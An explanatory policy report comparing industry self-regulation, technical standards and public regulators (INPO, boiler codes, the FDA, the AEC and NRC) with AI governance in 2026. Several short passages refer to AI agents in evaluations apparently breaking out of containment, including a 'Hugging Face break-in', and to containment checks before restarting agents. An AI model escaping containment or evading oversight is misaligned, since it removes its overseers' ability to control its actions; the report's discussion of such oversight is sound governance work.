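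The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its reports confidential but tells the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about serious problems. Its best-known case began in 1984, when inspectors found many safety failings at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut, and an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. According to *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011), INPO took time to gain this influence, as some members challenged it during its first five years.

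The industry's record improved. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that INPO's president gave the oil spill commission. In the 1980s a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 it produced about 91% and usually had no automatic shutdowns, and workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. Output mainly measures reliability, but frequent emergency shutdowns are a sign of trouble.

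Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the book behind much of INPO's reputation, treats this as a surprising success for self-regulation. But every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* recounts that the federal government also tightened its safety standards, raised penalties and hired 146 inspectors. Enforcement weakened again in the 1990s, after Congress turned against the NRC.

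Around the same time, many states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to independent companies. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) links deregulation and consolidation to a 10% rise in operating performance, mostly from shorter outages. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety also improved after the sales, but *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) corrected several problems with the data and methods in such research and found a much smaller effect. INPO probably contributed to the industry's improvement, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the regulator and the market.

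David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, thinks that INPO has failed at the main purpose of a system of discipline, which is to deal with owners who cannot or will not meet the rules. INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, so a plant that breaks federal rules must already have fallen below INPO's standards without INPO correcting it. Lochbaum (2008) lists eight plants with serious problems, most of them shut for more than a year, including Davis-Besse in Ohio, which had a near miss. He accepts that plants in general had improved and credits both the industry and the NRC.

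Other critics object to INPO's secrecy. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reported that a group linked to Ralph Nader had obtained what it said were confidential INPO reports from 1992 and 1993. The NRC's public reports mentioned fewer than half of the faults in them. An NRC spokesman replied that INPO's inspections went further than the NRC's. Confidentiality may well make plant staff franker with inspectors, but it also keeps people who live near a plant from learning its grade.

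INPO also depends on companies wanting to belong. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the chair of the NRC calling INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has used the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer federal inspections. Yet of nine companies in a government programme for new kinds of reactor, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. One of the others said it was too early to commit. If the NRC does less because it relies on INPO, companies outside INPO may get little scrutiny from either.

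### Why INPO may have done better than Responsible Care

INPO and Responsible Care both began after a disaster that damaged a whole industry's reputation, but they differed in almost everything else.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 160 of some 1,500 chemical firms | Every nuclear utility (26 in 2010) |
| Who could detect a breach | The company itself | Visiting inspectors |
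| What a breach cost | Expulsion in theory, mild pressure in practice | Embarrassment before other chief executives, dearer insurance and possibly a shutdown |
| Technology | Many products, with trade secrets | Similar reactors, with few secrets |
| Competition | Strong | Weak at first, because most utilities served their own regions |

King and Lenox suspect that the most important difference was the regulator behind INPO, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They suggest that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can both discover bad conduct and punish it. Responsible Care's later history gives some support to the need for punishment. The auditors who arrived in 2005 made breaches easier to detect, but the studies found no clear improvement. Detection may achieve little if a company that fails has little to lose. The auditors may also have been checking the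 wrong things, since a company can have excellent management procedures and still pollute.

The commission judged Responsible Care more favorably than these studies do, citing research that suggests executives of leading chemical firms pressured laggards at industry meetings. They may have done so, but they had to rely on what each company said about itself, without the inspectors' grades that INPO's executives saw.

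In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, James Ellis (2015), who ran INPO for several years, lists the nuclear industry's single transformative accident, weak competition, nearly identical technology and lack of trade secrets as reasons why others have found INPO hard to copy. The evidence on competition is mixed, because the sale of many reactors to independent companies does not seem to have made them less safe. A company that sells power on the open market loses income whenever its reactor shuts down, so safety is partly in its financial interest. Competition is probably more dangerous where a company can skip a precaution without losing sales.

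### AI companies' promises since 2023

AI companies have so far relied mainly on pledges. In July 2023 seven of them made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and eight more companies signed that September. They promised to make sure products were safe before release, to secure their systems and to earn public trust. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already in use.

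*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and most scored zero. A company with a low score may have kept its promises without disclosing the work, but the public cannot check this, which is a weakness in the commitments themselves.

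The companies' own safety frameworks are more specific. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. A framework lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The company tests its models for these abilities, and if a model crosses a threshold set in the framework, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. This improves on Responsible Care, whose codes set no limits on pollution. But as The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) points out, each company writes its own thresholds, runs its own tests, judges its own compliance and can change the rules.

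Several companies have changed their safety policies. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026 under competitive pressure. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Iowa Public Radio, 2026) reports that an outside review that July found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

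OpenAI's clause is easy to defend from the company's own position, because if the danger already exists, holding back a similar model loses customers and may protect nobody. But if every company adopts the same clause, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

However, Voss also reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and error) after researchers rated a model "Critical" under its framework, and that some business customers lost access in the middle of tasks. If that is right, OpenAI followed its framework even though doing so was expensive. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and they can be fined if they don't. They can still rewrite their frameworks if they publish the changes and their reasons.

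OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia made the latest joint promise, a White House accord, on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Its four points focus on independent audits and "robust internal controls". According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord means that the United States will stick to self-regulation for the major developers.

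Independent audits would be valuable. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required chemical plants to report their emissions, and they warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable public record, so an honest auditor could reveal a lot. But a "morally binding" promise carries no penalty for a bad result, and outside certification without penalties did little to improve Responsible Care.

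Voluntary commitments may also replace binding rules. The commission on the oil spill gives two examples. In 2004 an American financial regulator let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's head abandoned the programme during the 2008 crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electricity companies that had resisted regulation of toxic coal ash adopted a voluntary plan for handling it, and the federal environmental regulator reduced its involvement. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water.

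### Could an AI industry body punish a member?

No AI industry body can yet do what INPO does. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, helps its members share research and information about threats, but it does not grade them or impose penalties. A stronger body may follow. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an organisation to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed the idea in a July essay, using the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority as a model.

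That authority is stronger than INPO in one important way. American law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to belong to it, and it can fine or expel them under the supervision of a government agency. Expulsion puts a stockbroker out of business, whereas an AI company that left a voluntary industry body would lose little besides the right to say it was a member.

The AI industry has some of the conditions that helped INPO. The companies that train the most capable models are few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room. They also share a reputation to some extent. Barnett and King cite research that found a recall by one drug company cut the share prices of 50 rivals by 1%, and that General Motors lost more value from recalls by Ford and Chrysler than Ford and Chrysler did. A disaster at one AI company could likewise bring new restrictions on all of them.

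The AI industry also lacks other conditions for this kind of self-regulation. AI companies compete fiercely for the same customers, change their methods every few months, and guard those methods closely. An inspector on loan from OpenAI would learn things at Anthropic that Anthropic would not willingly tell a rival. Oil companies raised similar worries about trade secrets and the differences among their operations, and their executives also wanted assurances that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. These obstacles are serious, but they can shrink after a crisis. Nuclear officials later recalled that each utility had behaved like an "independent barony" until Three Mile Island.

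An AI version of INPO could protect companies' secrets by employing permanent inspectors instead of borrowing them from competitors, and by showing chief executives the grades without the technical details. Reproducing the consequences of a bad grade would be harder. *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities, so it could not close Peach Bottom by itself. INPO relied on an insurer that charged more for a poor grade and a regulator that could order a shutdown. An AI body would need partners with similar power, such as large customers that refuse to buy from a company with a failing grade, or a government agency that can stop a release.

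## Technical standards

Even a powerful inspector needs something definite to check. If the rule is only "take care with steam boilers", two honest inspectors could look at the same boiler and disagree about whether its owner had followed it. A *standard* is a written specification of how to build, test or manage something, which an outsider can use to check whether it was done that way. A boiler standard might include the instruction "fill the boiler with water, raise the pressure to 150 pounds per square inch and look for leaks".

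Standards differ in what they specify:

- A *design standard* covers how to make the thing, for instance with iron plates at least a quarter of an inch thick. An inspector can check it with a ruler, but it also forbids a better boiler made from thinner, stronger metal.
- A *performance standard* covers what the thing must do, such as hold one and a half times its normal pressure. Makers can choose how to achieve this, but somebody has to know a test that predicts safety.
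- A *management process standard* covers how the organisation must work. It might require the owner to name a person who checks the boiler every month and keeps a record. Such a standard can apply to technologies that nobody knows how to test, but a company can follow it perfectly and still own a dangerous boiler.

### Exploding steamboats

In the early nineteenth century, boilers on American steamboats often exploded. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that these explosions killed 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826, and several other states followed. According to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology, these laws had almost no effect because they covered only journeys within one state.

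The first federal law came in 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Congress wanted "skilled and competent" inspectors with no stake in making boilers. But *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that the law gave these inspectors no criteria. Their only income was the $5 a boat's owner paid for each inspection. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent, and even a careful look at a boiler was nearly useless without a pressure test.

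A second law, in 1852, set out inspectors' duties. Every year they had to test each boiler by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Boilermakers had to use iron plates stamped with their quality, and each boiler needed a safety valve in a locked case so the crew could not tamper with it. The government now paid the inspectors, who also licensed engineers and pilots.

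Averages of the yearly rates that Langlois and colleagues give for the western rivers show how the danger changed:

| | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first law (1825–38) | 34 | 286 |
| Between the laws (1839–52) | 9.3 | 88 |
| After the second law (1853–60) | 2.3 | 28 |

Boilers were already becoming safer before the 1838 law, so the improvement in the table does not show that the law worked. Langlois and colleagues found no statistically significant effect once they allowed for that trend. The 1852 law did make a difference. They calculate that if the earlier trend had continued, there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853 and 3.7 in 1860. The actual figure was 2.2 in both years.

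Part of the earlier improvement came from better equipment. On older boats, the pump that fed water to the boiler stopped whenever the boat did, so the water could run dangerously low at the dock. By 1852 many boats had a separate pump that kept running. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federally funded research on boilers may have done more for safety than the inspections, but they do not test this statistically.

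Not every official requirement worked. After 1852 the Treasury Department introduced the Evans safety guard, a patented device meant to prevent explosions. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the guard as a failure that the engineers on the boats fought against. Requiring a pressure test, unlike requiring the guard, does not commit the government to one inventor's device.

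### The boiler code of 1914

The steamboat laws did not cover factories. The United States had 159 boiler explosions in 1880, the year engineers founded the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. In March 1905 a boiler explosion flattened a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. No state then had a legal code for boilers, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. Massachusetts and Ohio soon wrote their own. By its own account, ASME started work in 1911 on a code that any state could use, and published it in 1915 as the 1914 edition, a 114-page book.

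The code turned the question of whether a boiler was strong enough into arithmetic. For the shell of a new boiler, the rule was:

maximum pressure = (S × t × E) ÷ (R × 5)

S is the strength of the steel, t is the thickness of the plate, E is the strength of the riveted joint as a fraction of the plate's strength, and R is the boiler's inner radius. The 5 is a safety margin, which limits the boiler to a fifth of the pressure that should burst it. For a boiler with a steel strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, a quarter-inch plate, a joint 80% as strong as the plate and an inner radius of 18 inches, anyone using the formula gets a limit of about 122 pounds per square inch.

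Deaths from boilers became rare. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which American inspectors set up in 1919, recorded 127 deaths from boilers and other pressure equipment from 1992 to 2001, or about 13 a year. It is much harder to say how much the code contributed to this. Counts of explosions are hard to interpret without counts of boilers, and electric motors replaced many factory steam engines while the states were adopting the code. The evidence for the 1852 law is better because Langlois and colleagues could compare explosions with the distance people travelled.

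### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

ASME, a private society, could not order anyone to follow its code. A voluntary standard becomes binding when somebody with power over a company refers to it.

A legislature or public agency can make a technical standard mandatory. California's Industrial Accident Commission, in its *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders*, printed the entire ASME code alongside the state's own rules and required a yearly inspection of most boilers. Insurers can also make compliance a condition of cover. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, had its own boiler standards by 1888, and the boiler manufacturers' association later adopted them, as Brennan recounts in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*.

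Customers can write a standard into a contract or prefer suppliers who follow it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* mentions companies that want a standard way to answer clients' questionnaires about AI risk. A court can also treat a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, even if the defendant never promised to follow it.

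The European Union has a formal procedure for giving standards legal effect, which the European Commission set out in February 2026 in answer to a complaint about AI standards:

1. The Commission asks a European standards organisation to write a standard for particular requirements in a law. For the AI Act, it asked CEN and CENELEC, which work together.
2. A committee of experts drafts the standard. Commission officials attend as observers, but they do not vote or write the technical content.
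3. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its original request.
4. If the standard is good enough, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. A company that follows the standard then gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means that the authorities assume it meets the corresponding legal requirements. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show in some other way that it obeys the law.

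### Why boilers suited standards

Boilers had advantages that AI lacks. The danger came mainly from one quantity, pressure, which a gauge could measure. When a boiler failed, everybody nearby knew it. Engineers also agreed on how to test boilers, though not on why they exploded. Experiments in the 1830s had disproved the popular theory that water inside a hot boiler turned into explosive hydrogen, but confusion about the cause lasted into the 1840s. The pressure test was useful even without an agreed explanation, because a boiler that leaks at 150 pounds per square inch is a bad risk at 100.

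An AI model has no single quantity like pressure. It may be harmless in one product and dangerous in another, and some of its failures, such as unfair hiring decisions, are visible only to someone who compares thousands of cases. The test methods are also still under discussion. In November 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a draft about measuring how much more people can do with an AI system's help. That month it also published a draft vocabulary for attacks on AI systems, meant to give later standards a common language (NIST, 2026).

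### AI standards in late 2026

Companies can already be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI. Certification is voluntary, and a certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit every year (*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, 2026). Auditors first spend a day or two reviewing the company's policies and documents, and later interview staff and watch them work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that the certificate does not show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

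NIST offers guidance instead of certificates. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. NIST (2026) released a draft successor in December, called the SI Risk Management Framework because American agencies now write "super intelligence" where they used to write "AI".

NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, gave more specific advice that October in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. One is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work after an incident. If this practice had applied in July, an auditor could have asked OpenAI to show that its repairs worked before it resumed the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

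The European standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the Commission requested them in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed a first deadline in April 2025 and a second that August. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the missing standards as one reason for amending the AI Act. Most rules for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

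EN 18286 reached the Official Journal in October 2026, the only one of the requested standards to have done so. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring the same legal benefit. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office found ISO/IEC 42001 not fully aligned with the Act.

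The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice, but signing it brings no presumption of conformity. One of the code's commitments covers who manages the most serious risks inside a company. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, lists four responsibilities that developers must allocate: oversight of risks, ownership of them, support and monitoring, and assurance. This resembles the map of duties that British banks must keep, except that no regulator has to approve each manager.

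| | What an auditor can verify | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company assesses AI risks, assigns the work and follows its own procedures | How much risk is acceptable |
| NIST's incident practices | Monitoring, records and shutdown plans exist, and someone checked containment before a restart | Whether the containment is strong enough |
| EN 18286 | The provider has a documented quality system and uses it | Whether that system makes a particular product safe |
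| EU code of practice, on risk responsibilities | Named people hold the four responsibilities and have staff, money and computing power | Whether those resources are sufficient and the company has a "healthy risk culture" |

Almost everything in the middle column concerns the company rather than its AI. An auditor can confirm that the company has a plan for managing its AI but does not test the AI itself, whereas the 1852 steamboat law required inspectors to pressure-test boilers.

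### Paperwork, incumbents and outdated tests

One objection to such audits is that they certify only paperwork. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 audits check whether management processes exist, but not whether staff understand the systems they manage. In the chemical industry, outside certification of the Responsible Care programme did little to cut pollution or accidents, which supports the objection.

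An ISO/IEC 42001 audit assesses a process, however competent the auditor. Defenders can reply that good auditors do more than read documents. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers the competence and consistency of the organisations that issue the certificates (ISO/IEC, 2025). Records also help later investigators by showing who was supposed to do what.

Examining the system as well would help more. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that guides an assessor step by step through a single AI system's fairness, reliability, security and other properties. This is closer to a boiler inspection, although the tools are immature. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) cites interviews with 35 auditors, which found that tools for evaluating AI are plentiful but do not do enough to hold anyone accountable.

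Another worry is that established companies will write rules that suit them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large firms dominate the drafting of AI standards. It had asked the Commission which organisations the experts drafting the standards worked for, and the Commission said it had no documents showing this. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

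The Commission answers that it reviews every standard before giving it legal effect, and that the European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards. The consumer group ANEC also contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But the public still cannot tell from this whose employees wrote a particular clause, and publishing the experts' employers would be an easy way to show it.

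A standard can still be useful when industry has influenced it. Steamboat owners got much of what they wanted from the 1852 law. The government took over the cost of inspections, and Congress dropped a rule that had treated any explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence. Explosions still became less common, probably because the law also included a test that a bad boiler would fail. Manufacturers also helped write the ASME code, which would have been hard to write without them.

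The objection about speed is harder to answer. In 2018 Alex Wang and colleagues published GLUE, a set of nine tests of how well programs understand English. By the middle of 2019 the best models had passed the researchers' estimate of human performance, so the tests were no longer much use for comparing models. The researchers released a harder version, SuperGLUE, and models passed its human score in early 2021. European standards take six years on average to develop, and the Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut this to four (The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). At the average pace, a European standard based on GLUE and begun in 2018 would have come out about five years after the test stopped being informative.

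Process standards age more slowly, which may be one reason AI has so many of them. A requirement to test a model before release will still make sense when today's tests are obsolete, but it does not specify which tests to use. One solution is to put the lasting duty in the law or the main standard and keep the tests in a separate document that experts can replace quickly. The Commission's proposal may help a little, because it would allow wider use of external technical specifications under defined conditions.

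Keeping test questions secret also helps, because a model may otherwise have seen the answers in training. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Models can still become too good for a secret test, and companies whose models pass have little reason to ask for a harder one, so somebody also needs the authority to withdraw the test.

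## Public regulators

A standards committee can replace an outdated test, but it cannot stop a company from selling a product that fails the new one. A *regulator* can. It is a public body with legal power to set rules, inspect, and forbid or penalise, and it may have any of these powers:

- *Rule-making* turns a broad law, such as "medicines must be safe", into requirements that a company can follow.
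- *Inspection* lets officials enter a factory, read its records and question its staff without the owner's permission.
- *Approval before sale* keeps a product off the market until the regulator agrees to it.
- *Recall* takes a product back after it has gone on sale.
- *Penalties* range from fines to the loss of a licence.

Few regulators have all five. America's car safety regulator can order a recall, but carmakers certify their own new models. New medicines need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the agency usually has to ask the maker to recall a bad one.

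A regulator that approves products in advance has to predict what they will do. It needs a test whose results also apply in ordinary use, a decision about how much risk is acceptable, and data, which usually come from the company. Punishing a company after a harm requires knowing that the harm happened, what caused it and which rule the company broke. This takes less foresight, but a fine can't reverse a death, and it may not deter a company that expects to escape detection or go bankrupt. Approval therefore makes most sense for severe, permanent harms. It is less useful for diffuse harms that take 20 years to appear, because no trial before sale lasts that long.

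### How American medicines law grew

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that already worked well as a tablet. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had checked the liquid's taste, smell and appearance but not its safety, because no law required safety tests. The medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

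The 1906 law dealt mainly with false labels. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. The company's owner said, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part."

The following year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which made companies send the FDA evidence that a new medicine was safe before they sold it. But if the FDA did not object within 60 days, or 180 if it asked for more time, the company could start selling. The Act also let the FDA inspect factories.

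Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the FDA, worked under that rule when an American company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. Germans had been taking it as a sedative since 1957. Kelsey thought the safety evidence was poor and kept sending the application back before the deadline. In November 1961 the German maker withdrew the drug, which had caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies around the world. The United States had only a small number of cases, most of them caused by tablets the company had given to more than 1,000 doctors for what it described as research.

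In 1962 Congress changed the law again. A company now had to show in well-controlled studies that a medicine was effective as well as safe, and could not sell it until the FDA approved it. The FDA also gained control over trials on patients, which addressed the loophole that had let thalidomide in. The requirement for proof of effectiveness had little to do with thalidomide. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating high prices and useless medicines since 1959, but could not get a strong bill passed until the disaster won it enough votes.

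The new requirement did expose a real problem. The FDA reviewed more than 3,000 medicines it had allowed between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged about 1,000 of them ineffective.

### Lives saved by caution and lives lost to delay

Reviewing medicines before approval can also cause deaths, because it delays the good ones. Suppose companies invent ten medicines in a year. Nine would each save 500 lives a year, and the tenth would kill 5,000 people before anyone noticed. A one-year review that catches the bad medicine prevents those 5,000 deaths, but the delay causes 4,500 others. If the same review takes 15 months, the delay causes 5,625 deaths and the review does more harm than good. The dispute about the FDA is largely about which of these cases is closer to reality.

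The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new medicines by more than half and left patients worse off overall. Critics replied that the number had started to fall before 1962 and was falling in other countries too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had no such law for most of the 1960s. The number of new medicines per dollar of research fell by a factor of about six in the United States and three in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, then the law halved it and other causes account for the rest of the fall.

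Dale Gieringer, writing in the *Cato Journal* in 1985, estimated that delays in American drug approval led to between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade. He estimated that stricter review saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives a decade compared with countries that approved drugs faster. This comparison leaves out the weak medicines that companies abandon because they know the FDA will demand proof. The other countries also had regulators, so the comparison supports having a faster FDA rather than no FDA.

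Both critics and defenders of slow drug approval have cited practolol, a heart medicine once sold in Britain but not in America. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that it could save 10,000 American lives a year. It then turned out to damage some patients' eyes and cause fatal abdominal disease in a few, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Other drugs of the same type proved safe and useful, so American patients did lose something by waiting for them.

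In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines, and reviews became faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews gained patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that medicines later withdrawn as unsafe lost patients at most 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that medicines approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999 after a six-month review, and its maker withdrew it in 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated that it caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States during that time.

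A slower review might not have detected the dangers of Vioxx, because the clearest evidence came from larger and longer trials that finished after approval. Congress responded in 2007 by letting the FDA order new studies and warnings for medicines already on sale.

Regulators also have a reason to err on the side of delay. When a bad medicine kills a patient, the family can complain to Congress, but a patient who dies waiting for a good one may never have heard of it. People with AIDS were an exception because they knew which drugs they were waiting for. After they besieged the FDA's offices in 1988, the agency sped up access to treatments for deadly diseases. On balance, the estimates suggest that the FDA was too slow with important medicines before 1992. They do not show that companies should sell medicines without approval, since nobody has been able to compare the United States with a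 modern country that doesn't require it.

### A regulator that also promoted the industry

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a harder job than the FDA because it had to promote the industry it regulated. Congress created it in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology, and in 1954 told it to make weapons, promote commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from the dangers of that power. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, the regulator's own history, judges that these jobs "proved to be incompatible" in a single agency (Walker and Wellock, 2010).

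The US Atomic Energy Commission wanted its rules to protect the public without discouraging private companies, which were already nervous about the cost. One commissioner, Willard Libby, worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The technology was also so new that the commission's staff could not write general standards for reactors and had to judge each application separately.

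A company needed two approvals to run a nuclear plant. The first, a construction permit, required only "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant without undue risk. For the second, the AEC checked the finished plant and decided whether it could load fuel. This let construction start while engineers were still working on safety questions, but the owner had already spent a great deal of money by the time the AEC made its second decision.

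In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, near Detroit. Outside experts advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The AEC kept their report from the public and granted the permit anyway. In response, Congress made the experts' committee permanent in 1957 and its reports on reactor applications public. Trade unions sued to stop construction, but the Supreme Court allowed it to continue in 1961, partly because the AEC would still have to approve the reactor before it could run. The AEC later gave that approval. In 1966 part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

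By the early 1970s some of the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) own scientists were testifying that it had dismissed their doubts about emergency cooling systems. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. It gave the work of promoting nuclear power and developing weapons to what later became the Department of Energy, and the work of regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

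Four years later, after the accident at Three Mile Island, President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and college president. The commission found that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC, which had a new name and a narrower mission but had inherited most of its staff and habits from the AEC.

Most of the failings the Kemeny commission found at the NRC were unrelated to promoting nuclear power. The NRC concentrated on licensing plants and gave much less attention to how they ran afterwards. It studied huge, sudden equipment failures and neglected small faults made worse by confused operators, as happened at Three Mile Island. It also had no reliable way to learn from experience. In September 1977, the kind of valve that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there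 also turned off the emergency cooling too soon. That reactor was running at low power and was not harmed. People at the NRC and the manufacturer knew about the incident, but nobody made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island did. Similarly, OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face attack did not reach the people who needed them.

Some critics think the split created the opposite fault, because a regulator that is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for electricity may keep asking for more studies. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, then ordered none for decades. But orders had begun to collapse before the NRC could have had much effect, as interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly. In 2024 Congress nevertheless told the NRC to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear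 power. This instruction is much weaker than the one Congress gave the AEC, but it comes from the same worry about losing those benefits.

### Europe's powers over AI

The European Union is the furthest ahead among Western governments in regulating general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or take it off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

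The Commission does not approve these models before sale, but developers of the most capable ones must notify it, assess the risks and reduce them. The EU can inspect and recall such models and impose penalties, but it lacks the most important power in medicines law, which is to block a product from sale until it has been approved.

Its first major test may come soon. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. Publicly, the Commission confirms only that it asked the companies for information and is assessing their replies.

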